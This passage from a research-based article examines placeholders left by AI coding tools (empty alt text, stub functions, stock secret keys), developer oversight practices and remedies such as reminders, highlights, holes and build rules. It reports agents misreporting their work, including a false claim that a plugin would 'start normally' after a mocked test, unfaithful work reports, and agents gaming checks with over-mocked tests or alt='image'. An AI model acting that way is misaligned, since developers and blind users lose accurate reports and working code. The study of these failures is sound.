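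### Would people miss placeholders in the same way?

The researchers had planted all the silent defects, which were logic faults rather than placeholders. Some placeholders should be easier to catch, because anyone who reads the code can see a TODO comment or a function that contains only `return true` without inventing a test. The defect in the class times was much less obvious. The code used `<=` instead of `<`, so it merged back-to-back classes.

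Other placeholders are probably harder to catch. The participants had one short function to inspect, a list of every requirement and a warning that the checks were incomplete. A developer reviewing a change across ten files may have none of these, and the request for a flood gallery might not mention image descriptions. Running the code on a well-chosen example exposes the refund fault, and testing a declined card would expose the payment stub, but an empty image description won't look wrong on the screen in any example.

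The 39% therefore can't be used as an estimate for placeholders. People would probably miss placeholders in the same way, though, because the gallery would also pass general checks. The page opens, the tests succeed, and an agent asked whether everything is fine may well answer yes. Automation bias could have contributed to the failures, but the experiment can't separate its effect from the difficulty of the defects.

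### How experienced developers oversee agents

Professionals working on their own projects may take more care than participants in laboratory studies. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents for work at least weekly. Thirteen had seven or more years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they concern older agents.

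Much of the developers' oversight came before the agent wrote any code. Some kept a file of project instructions for the agent, or a list of things it must never delete, while others used the default settings. Many agreed on a plan with the agent first. They also divided the work into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer sometimes wrote the crucial lines by hand when the agent's plan repeatedly failed to address the main problem.

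The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Afterwards they looked through the diff, ran tests or asked another model to review the code. How closely they looked depended on the job. One developer of software that other teams relied on said, "I read every single line." Another, who was making a demo prototype, was content to let the agent "run wild". Reviewing was also repetitive, because each fix the agent made might have changed other lines too.

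Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts in these reviews. Each could let a different placeholder through:

| Shortcut | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | Empty descriptions, where the plan included writing them |
| Treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Any placeholder that the tests do not cover |
| Skimming the summary and parts of the code | A stub with a sensible name |
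| Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area | `alt=""`, for someone who does not know what it means |

One developer looked over every method signature, the line that gives a function's name and inputs, before submitting code. This helps catch unnecessary functions, but it doesn't reveal stubs, because their signatures look the same as those of finished functions. Another developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they weren't qualified to judge Go code.

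Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as a necessary adaptation to the amount of code agents produce, not as laziness. Their participants gave agents fairly small tasks, which kept the reviews manageable. Longer tasks would make the shortcuts more tempting.

These accounts suggest that agents have shifted developers' attention from individual lines to plans, tests and summaries. That may improve program design, since developers can correct a bad plan before the agent writes any code. But it probably also makes them more likely to miss a placeholder, which may occupy a single line, though this matters little if they would have accepted the line anyway.

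### Tests that use mock objects

Trusting the tests is reasonable only if they are good, and agents now write many of them. These tests often contain mock objects, which stand in for real components and return replies that the programmer has set in advance. For example, a test of an online shop should not charge a real card, so the programmer replaces the bank's service with a mock that returns "approved".

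This is normal practice. The mock stays in the test and out of the finished shop, so unlike a placeholder, it doesn't need replacing. But it can hide a placeholder in the shop's code. If the mock bank approves every card and the test checks only that purchases succeed, a payment check containing only `return true` will pass.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits made in 2025 to 2,168 public projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. (The paper's summary gives the 36% as a share of all the agents' commits, but its tables show that it covers only commits that changed tests.)

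Part of the gap comes from differences between projects. In the 179 projects where agents were most active, the typical figures were 36% for agents and 28% for other commits, which the researchers class as a small effect. In less active projects, the difference was negligible. Some of the other commits may contain AI-generated code, because the researchers could recognise an agent's work only if the commit named the agent.

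Agents also changed tests more often, in 23% of their commits compared with 13% of the others. The paper's counts imply that 15% of the agents' commits changed tests without adding mocks, compared with 10% of the others, so agents were not just writing mocked tests in place of ordinary ones. Hora and Robbes did not judge whether any of the mocks were harmful.

A mock is useful only if it behaves enough like the real component. Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, tested whether models and agents could write suitable ones. They took 165 sets of tests for real Java and Python projects, removed the parts that concerned mocks, and had the tools write them again. The missing parts were the mock objects, their preset replies, and checks on how the program used them. (Testers call the preset replies stubs, which is a different meaning from an unfinished function.)

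In their example, a shop's program should ask the bank again if the connection times out, but stop once the bank approves the payment. In the test, the mock bank times out on the first request and approves the second. A faulty version of the program then sends a third request. The correct and faulty versions both report a successful payment, so a test that checks only the result passes both. The test catches the fault only if it also checks that the program contacted the bank exactly twice.

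Agents were much better than a model alone at producing Java tests that ran and passed. DeepSeek-v4-pro succeeded 44% of the time by itself and between 71% and 89% of the time inside three different agents. But tests could pass even when their mocks didn't behave as they should. The researchers scored the mocks' preset replies from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched those in the reference tests. For Python, the same model scored about 64 alone and 49 on average inside the agents, although its tests passed about as often either way. For Java, the agents scored higher, averaging 69 compared with 62 for the six models that worked alone.

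Giving the agents more time produced more passing tests but not more faithful mocks. An agent can keep revising a test until it passes, and the test may pass even if the mock gives the wrong replies. A reply that differs from the real component's isn't always a mistake, since two different replies can test the same behaviour. The agents also didn't have the real components' code, so they had to infer how those components behaved.

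In one case from the study of work reports, an agent tried to fix a plugin that froze when the program started. It tested the plugin with a mock in place of the program's real services, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the developer that the program should "start normally", but it froze again when the developer tried it.

### When agents do the checking

An agent can also search a whole project for placeholders such as `TODO`, `supersecretkey` or `alt=""` within seconds, run an accessibility checker, and open each photograph to write the missing description. This leaves the developer with much less checking to do, especially on a page with sixty images.

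They do not necessarily do this unprompted. The agents that built websites for Huq, Haider and colleagues tested their work but not its accessibility. Results are better when someone tells the tool what to look for, as the Brazilian researchers did when they gave Copilot an accessibility checker's error messages.

The study of work reports measured something similar. Its detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, compares each claim in an agent's report with the record of what the agent did. It follows a list of ways reports go wrong, such as treating a passed test as proof that the whole feature works. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

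| | Detector with the list | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims it caught | 87% | 60% |
| Alarms that were wrong | 9% | 21% |

In one report, an agent described a page as having "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down, but the page had a "Load more" button. The detector caught the error, but the simple request did not. Specific instructions probably helped the model for the same reason that specific tests helped the people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

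The detector can check only the claims in a report. If the report on the flood gallery contains nothing about image descriptions, the detector has no false claim to find. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that such omissions are common. To catch them, a developer would need an agent that inspects the code itself.

*A-JIT* (2026) describes a way to make unfinished code easier for an agent to find. In the programming language Bosque, a programmer or agent can mark missing code as a "hole" and attach details such as the type of result it should produce. Because holes are part of the language, software can recognise them reliably without relying on the wording of comments, and an agent can fill them in later. This would suit a payment check that nobody has written yet, but it would not help with an empty description that the agent wrote as ordinary HTML, because nothing would mark it as a hole.

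## What gets placeholders replaced?

The remedy researchers have tested most directly is CodeA11y, an accessibility add-on for Copilot that reminds developers to finish what Copilot left undone. Mowar and colleagues built it after the 16 participants in their first study submitted pages with empty image descriptions, then tested it with 20 new participants.

When a developer types a request to CodeA11y in Copilot's chat window, three GPT-4o agents handle it in turn. The first writes the code. Its instructions are to assume the developer knows nothing about accessibility, and to point out where a meaningful value belongs instead of writing a placeholder variable. The second reads the error log of axe, an automatic accessibility checker, and suggests fixes for errors related to the conversation. The third checks the new code for steps the developer still has to do by hand, such as replacing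 a placeholder, and shows a one-line reminder in the editor.

The second agent can't help with an empty description because the checker accepts it. None of the agents receives the pictures, so CodeA11y can display a prompt for a description of the flood photograph, but the developer has to write it.

### Did CodeA11y work?

The new participants were again mostly students who did not know the accessibility guidelines. They did the same four tasks as in the first study, two with CodeA11y and two with ordinary Copilot. The researchers renamed CodeA11y "Codally" and described it as a general assistant to hide its purpose. They scored each page from 0 to 2, as before. The last column is recalculated from the published averages and spreads, assuming ten people did each task with each tool.

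| Task | Mean with Copilot | Mean with CodeA11y | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form labels and keyboard navigation | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.017 |
| Button contrast | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.09 |
| Alt text | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Link text | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.18 |

Mowar and colleagues report the first three differences as statistically significant (p < 0.05). The alt text and button contrast results meet that threshold only in a one-sided test, which can detect improvement but not whether the tool made things worse. For alt text, the t-value of 1.9 gives a p-value of 0.037 in a one-sided test and 0.074 in the usual two-sided one. A one-sided test is legitimate if researchers choose it in advance, but it is more lenient. The form result is significant in both tests, but it would narrowly miss the 0.0125 threshold set by the Bonferroni correction, a common way to adjust for running four tests at once.

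The alt text result also depends on only a few people. Only one set of ten scores fits the CodeA11y group's mean and spread: three people scored 2, one scored 1 and six scored 0. With Copilot, one person scored 1 and nine scored 0. So three people ended up with good descriptions using CodeA11y and none did using Copilot, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in five.

The evidence is better for the tool as a whole. CodeA11y users scored higher than Copilot users on all four tasks, earning 55 of a possible 80 points compared with 30. But the study had no group working without AI. In the first study, people without Copilot averaged 0.5 for alt text, which isn't far below 0.7.

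### What people did with the reminders

At first the reminders appeared in floating boxes, which the editor removed sooner than the researchers expected, so some participants missed them. After eight participants, the researchers switched to boxes that stay on the screen until the user closes them. Participants paid attention to these initially, but later just closed them. Alt text scores were higher with the second kind of box, but the groups were too small to compare properly.

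Some participants noticed the advice and didn't follow it, so forgetting can't be the whole problem. One recalled a hint from CodeA11y about using alt text but said, "I don't think I implemented that." Others said they were concentrating on the task, which they thought was unrelated to accessibility. Participants also occasionally deleted CodeA11y's accessible code while adjusting how a page looked.

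Nobody using CodeA11y submitted an empty description. The reminders may be the reason, or the first agent may have followed its instructions not to write empty strings. The study tested the three agents only together, so its results can't separate these explanations.

### Is a meaningless description better than none?

Half of the people using CodeA11y still wrote uninformative alt text. Suppose the flood photograph now has `alt="image"` instead of `alt=""`. Mowar and colleagues count non-empty alt text as a partial success, because a checker would no longer treat the picture as decorative. But a basic checker reports no error for either value.

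For the flood photograph, the meaningless word "image" is still a small improvement, mainly on a project that checks for generic words. GitHub's alt text checker can flag it, and a blind reader learns that there is a picture. The study did not credit this improvement in its scoring. On a decorative border, however, the same word only distracts the reader, and a developer who has learned to type "image" to get rid of a reminder will probably type it there too.

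Developers might write better image descriptions if tools asked for them more clearly. Mowar and colleagues suggest that a tool could ask what is in the picture instead of asking for "alternative text", a term that many developers don't know. *A Dataset of Alt Texts from HCI Publications* (2022) describes two earlier studies of such guidance. In one, novice web workers described scientific images better when the software asked for particular details, such as the type of image, its title and the units it showed. In the other, screen reader users ranked descriptions that authors had written with three different forms. They generally preferred descriptions from a form that listed suggestions beside a single text box to those from PowerPoint's form or a form with a separate box for each question. Neither study concerned programmers, but both suggest that the wording of a reminder matters as well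 as its timing.

### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A tool could also colour the parts of a suggestion that are most likely to need changing. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of choosing those parts in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. Thirty programmers at a large American technology company each did three Python tasks, starting from faulty code written by Codex, with up to ten minutes per task.

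For one task, participants saw the code without highlights. For another, the highlights marked tokens to which Codex had given a low probability. For a third, the highlights marked tokens that at least four of six other programmers had edited when asked to correct the same code beforehand. Nine programmers made these corrections, six for each task. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of code.

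| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens that others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Highlights based on other people's edits made programmers faster than highlights based on probability. Their advantage over having no highlights was less certain (p = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. The time limit probably hid part of the effect, since it cut off 70% of attempts in each of the two slower conditions.

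Programmers changed 65% of the tokens marked by the edit-based highlights, compared with 47% of the same tokens without highlights, so the highlights drew them to the right places. Highlighting tokens that Codex had given a low probability had hardly any effect. Codex gives a new variable's name a low probability because many names would work, which doesn't mean the name is wrong.

Highlights based on a model's token probabilities can miss placeholders. A model that has seen `alt=""` on countless pages may give it a high probability, so the flood photograph's missing description would go unmarked. Highlights based on edits could miss it too. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that if people never correct a certain kind of mistake, a system that learns from their corrections won't mark it. If developers routinely left image descriptions empty, a system trained on their edits would learn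 not to mark the empty ones.

The study also built its edit-based highlighting from corrections to exactly the same code, which is the most favourable version of the method. The researchers did not build a general version, though one could be trained on the data coding tools already collect on developers' edits.

### Code that isn't there

Highlights can't mark missing code. In one task, programmers had to convert a number to base 7. Codex's answer added a stray zero to every result and failed to handle one special case. The edit-based highlight marked the stray zero. Three of the nine people who saw it passed the tests but left out the special case. People in the other two conditions made the same mistake about as often (five of 21), so the highlight may not have caused it. But those who saw the highlight submitted their faulty answers sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with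 7.5 for those with no highlights.

Several participants assumed that unhighlighted code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." Automation bias leads to errors of omission in the same way, but here people rely on the highlights instead of the code. The researchers warn that highlighting may only shift the bias in this way.

An editor can highlight an empty string in colour because its quotation marks are in the file. It can't highlight missing code, such as an omitted `alt` attribute or the absent check on a server's identity in the Java experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest marking the margin wherever code is likely to be missing.

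Participants also complained that a highlight did not show them what to do. *HiLDe* (2025), a later design, addresses this by showing alternatives to each uncertain token and explaining how they differ. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) aims to improve the highlights themselves through more reliable estimates of which lines will need changing.

### Leaving a hole instead of a guess

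A model could also leave the value blank. *Learning to Complete Code with Sketches* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2021) presents Grammformer, a model that leaves explicit holes where it is uncertain and continues with the code after them. In the paper's example, a program has just read its first input from the command line, and the developer starts a new line. Grammformer suggests `■ = sys.argv[2]`, which reads the second input but leaves the variable name blank. The developer's actual line was `ID = sys.argv[2]`.

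Most models write code from left to right, so they must generate a name before the code that follows it. Grammformer instead uses the programming language's grammar to divide a slot for a whole statement into smaller slots. It fills the ones it can and leaves the rest as holes.

To train such a model, the researchers needed a score that discourages both wrong guesses and needless holes:

score = (1 if the suggestion fits the real line, otherwise 0) × (tokens written ÷ tokens in the real line)

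A hole matches any text. The real line in the example has eight tokens and the suggestion supplies seven, so it scores 7/8, or 0.875. A complete line with the wrong name would score 0, as would a suggestion that is only a hole. Training combined this score with a second one that gives partial credit for similar text. On C# code, Grammformer averaged 0.47, compared with 0.42 for ordinary models that always write complete lines. On Python, it averaged 0.21, compared with at most 0.18 for the ordinary models. Guo and colleagues tested Grammformer only on existing code and say that studies with people are still needed.

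Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023), in *R-U-SURE?*, add uncertainty marks to the output of an ordinary model without retraining it. Their system has the model write 31 versions of the code and treats each one as something the developer might have wanted. It then shows one version and marks the parts that differ in too many of the others. In a simplified example, a token that the developer keeps earns 1 point if unmarked and 0.7 if marked, while a token that the developer has to delete costs 1 point if unmarked and 0.3 if marked. If *p* is the chance that the developer will keep the token, the expected scores are:

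- unmarked: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1
- marked: 0.7*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.3

Marking scores higher when *p* is below 0.7. If the 31 versions describe the flood photograph in many different ways, the description gets a mark. But if 25 of them contain `alt=""`, the estimate of *p* is about 0.81, so the empty string goes unmarked.

The full system can also mark a gap between two tokens where code may be missing, which addresses one of the weaknesses of highlighting. On 45,000 examples from existing files, it was more accurate than methods based on token probabilities at predicting where the real code would differ from the suggestion. Johnson and colleagues did not test it with developers. The system took between a second and a minute per suggestion, too slow for code completion, though they were exploring a faster version.

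Both systems leave a gap only where the model's confidence is low, so neither would reliably catch a placeholder that the model has learned to predict with high confidence. A tool could instead follow a fixed rule, such as always leaving a gap for the description of an image it hasn't been given.

Code editors already have a simple way to display such holes, called tab stops. When a programmer inserts a ready-made snippet in VS Code, the cursor jumps to the first value that needs filling in, and pressing Tab moves it to the next. Typing `img` and pressing Tab in an HTML file, for example, produces an image element with one stop for the file name and another for the alt text. The developer therefore reaches the empty alt text while adding the image, before the page works and the job feels finished. But they can press Tab again and leave it empty. There seem to be no experiments on whether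 tab stops lead developers to write alt text more often.

### Making a leftover stop the build or the program

Developers can ignore a reminder or a highlight more easily than code that won't build. Many projects run a linter, a program that checks code against a list of rules, before they accept a change. ESLint, a popular linter for JavaScript, has an optional rule that reports comments containing "TODO", "FIXME" or "XXX". If a team treats these reports as errors, nobody can merge the change until the comment is gone. By default, the rule doesn't report "Add your text here", but the team can add that phrase to the rule's list.

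Developers can satisfy a rule about comments by deleting the comment and leaving `alt=""` in place, so the rule works best alongside one that checks the value itself. An ESLint accessibility add-on reports images with no `alt` attribute but, like other checkers, accepts an empty one.

Developers can also switch a rule off. *Altify* (Haque and Csallner, 2026) notes that developers often disable warnings about missing descriptions in Android Lint, the standard linter for Android apps. An earlier version of that work, *Early Accessibility* (Haque, 2025), says only that developers "sometimes" look for ways to do so. Developers will probably feel more pressure to disable a rule that blocks every change than one that only prints a warning, particularly if the blocking rule raises false alarms.

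A program can check for default secret keys itself. Apache Superset, a tool for making charts from databases, refuses to start if its secret key is still the one it came with, except in debug or test mode, where it only prints a warning. Developers can therefore keep using the default key on their own machines, but Superset won't start with it on a public server, where it would be dangerous.

This check detects only one known key. An AI tool that writes a new application may choose `supersecretjwt` or something else, so it is safer for the code to read the key from the server's settings. In Python, `os.environ["SECRET_KEY"]` does this and raises an error if the key is missing. But `os.environ.get("SECRET_KEY", "supersecretkey")`, which looks much the same, brings back the silent defect by using the stock key whenever the setting is missing.

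Similarly, a team's own image component could require either a description or the word `decorative`, and reject an image with neither. Developers could then no longer use an empty string both for images that need no description and for images that nobody has described. Someone could still mark the flood photograph as decorative, but they would have to write a false label, which a colleague could find with a text search.

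Such rules may suit coding agents well, because an agent usually keeps working until its checks pass. Huq and colleagues found accessibility faults in all 90 of their agent-built websites, and they conclude that the software around an agent has to deal with accessibility instead of leaving it to the model and the developer's awareness. But an agent can cheat a rule as easily as a person can. If the build fails because an image's description is empty, the agent can add `alt="image"`, which passes the check without describing the image.

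### Having the tool write the value

The most direct remedy is to replace the placeholder with a real value automatically. Haque and Csallner's system, Altify, drafts descriptions for icons in Android apps while the developer is building the screen.

Haque and Csallner first surveyed 52 developers, 60% of whom had less than a year's experience with mobile apps. By far the most popular time to receive automatic descriptions, chosen by 44%, was when adding an item to the screen's code. Only 16% preferred to wait until at least one screen was complete. The researchers argue that by then developers have lost track of the details they need to judge a draft. Most respondents (79%) also said it was important to be able to edit or approve the descriptions.

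When a developer adds an icon, Altify collects its image, any words in the picture, its name in the code, and the names of the items around it. It sends these to a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 1,425 icons, and requests a description of two to seven words. For an icon named `rewind_button` in a meditation app, Haque's earlier version generated "go back 15 seconds", which exactly matched a human description. A rival model given only the picture generated "refresh".

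The researchers compared Altify's drafts with human descriptions of 1,635 icons, using a measure that rewards shared distinctive words. Altify scored 138, the best rival working from an unfinished screen scored 124, and GPT-4o without the extra training scored 62. In Haque's earlier study, four people rated descriptions of 50 icons from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from. The system's best version and the human descriptions both averaged 4.1. But one of the four raters was an author, and the human descriptions were written not by the app's developers but by people who had seen only a screenshot and a short summary of the app.

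No developers have yet used the system on a real project. In the earlier study, 24 people watched a four-minute video of it and rated its usefulness at 4.2 out of 5, but the rating shows only how attractive they found the idea.

Icons are also an easier case than photographs because an icon's name in the code often indicates its purpose, while a filename like `photo-17.jpg` doesn't. A model given the flood photograph could describe the water and the bridge, but it would need the story to identify the bridge, and an editor might have chosen the picture to show something else.

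### When the draft is wrong

Some of Altify's drafts are wrong in ways that are easy to miss. In one app, Altify gave the label "play button" to an icon that looked like the triangle on a video player but opened an advertisement. A sighted developer might well make the same mistake at a glance, and a blind user would press the button expecting a video. Haque and Csallner examined 50 of Altify's lowest-scoring drafts and attributed most of the mismatches to ambiguity, where the draft was often a reasonable description in different words. In 11 of the 50, though, Altify got the label wrong because of how the icon looked.

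People who edit AI drafts do not reliably catch the errors in them. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 beginners writing audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video. Good AI drafts saved them time and effort, but the existing wording could influence their edits, and subtle inaccuracies sometimes survived. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written statements about what a piece of code does. They judged 74% of the correct statements accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

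Knowing about accessibility isn't enough either. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures*, Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues (2026) studied 12 people whose job includes making course materials accessible. The participants wrote alt text for figures from human-computer interaction (HCI) papers, first by themselves and then with ChatGPT. By themselves, they used the full 50 minutes and two didn't finish. With ChatGPT, they all finished four figures within 20 minutes, and subject experts rated the assisted descriptions higher overall. Some of the speed gain may have come from practice, because everyone worked without ChatGPT first.

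Yet fewer than 10% of the participants' exchanges with ChatGPT were attempts to improve a draft, and participants who understood alt text but knew little about the subject of the figures tended to accept its text without checking it. App developers, by contrast, often know what their icons do but not what makes a good description, so they may be better at spotting a false draft if they read it.

Whether drafts are worth the risk depends on how often they are wrong and how much harm a false description does. Suppose a site has 100 photographs to describe. If the AI leaves the descriptions blank, developers fill in 20 and leave 80 empty. If it drafts them, 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and developers correct 3 of the wrong ones, leaving 7 false. On these invented figures, drafting is better unless one false description does more harm than about 11 missing ones (80 ÷ 7). That seems very unlikely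 for holiday snapshots. For a diagram showing how to take a medicine, a false description could easily do that much harm, and a blank that stops the build would be safer.

Generating draft text is harder to defend when nobody has to review it. Haque's earlier version put its text directly into the app's layout file. Altify instead suggests text that the developer can accept, revise or regenerate, which at least gives the developer a chance to check it. Showing the picture beside the draft would make checking quicker, much as highlighting the route did in the maze experiments.

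### Which remedy for which cause?

The remedies work on different causes, and researchers have tested few of them on actual placeholders.

| Remedy | Cause it mainly addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| CodeA11y's reminders | Forgetting, and some missing knowledge | 20 people; no empty alt text, but weak evidence of better descriptions |
| Questions about the picture | Missing knowledge | Small studies of people writing descriptions, not of programmers |
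| Highlighting | Cost of checking | 30 programmers; some time saved, no clear gain in correctness |
| Explicit holes | Default effect, because there is no value to keep | Tests on existing code, not on people |
| Tab stops | Forgetting | Everyday use, no known experiment |
| Rules that stop the build or the program | Forgetting and default effect | Everyday use, no known experiment; developers disable some warnings |
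| Automatic drafts | Effort of writing, and missing knowledge | Good scores for icons; faster and better work by 12 professionals; no trial in app development |

None of these remedies clearly reduces automation bias. Highlights and drafts could increase it by giving people another automated aid to trust. Asking the developer for the missing value avoids this, but only if the developer is willing to answer.

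The best choice also varies with the placeholder. A program can exit at startup if it finds a stock key, and the developer can respond to the error without special knowledge. An unfinished payment check should also raise an error instead of returning `true`. Image descriptions need more judgement. If the tool has access to the image and the surrounding page, showing a draft description beside the image is probably the most promising remedy, since it removes most of the work that people in these studies avoided. Without that access, the tool should omit the description and make the build fail.
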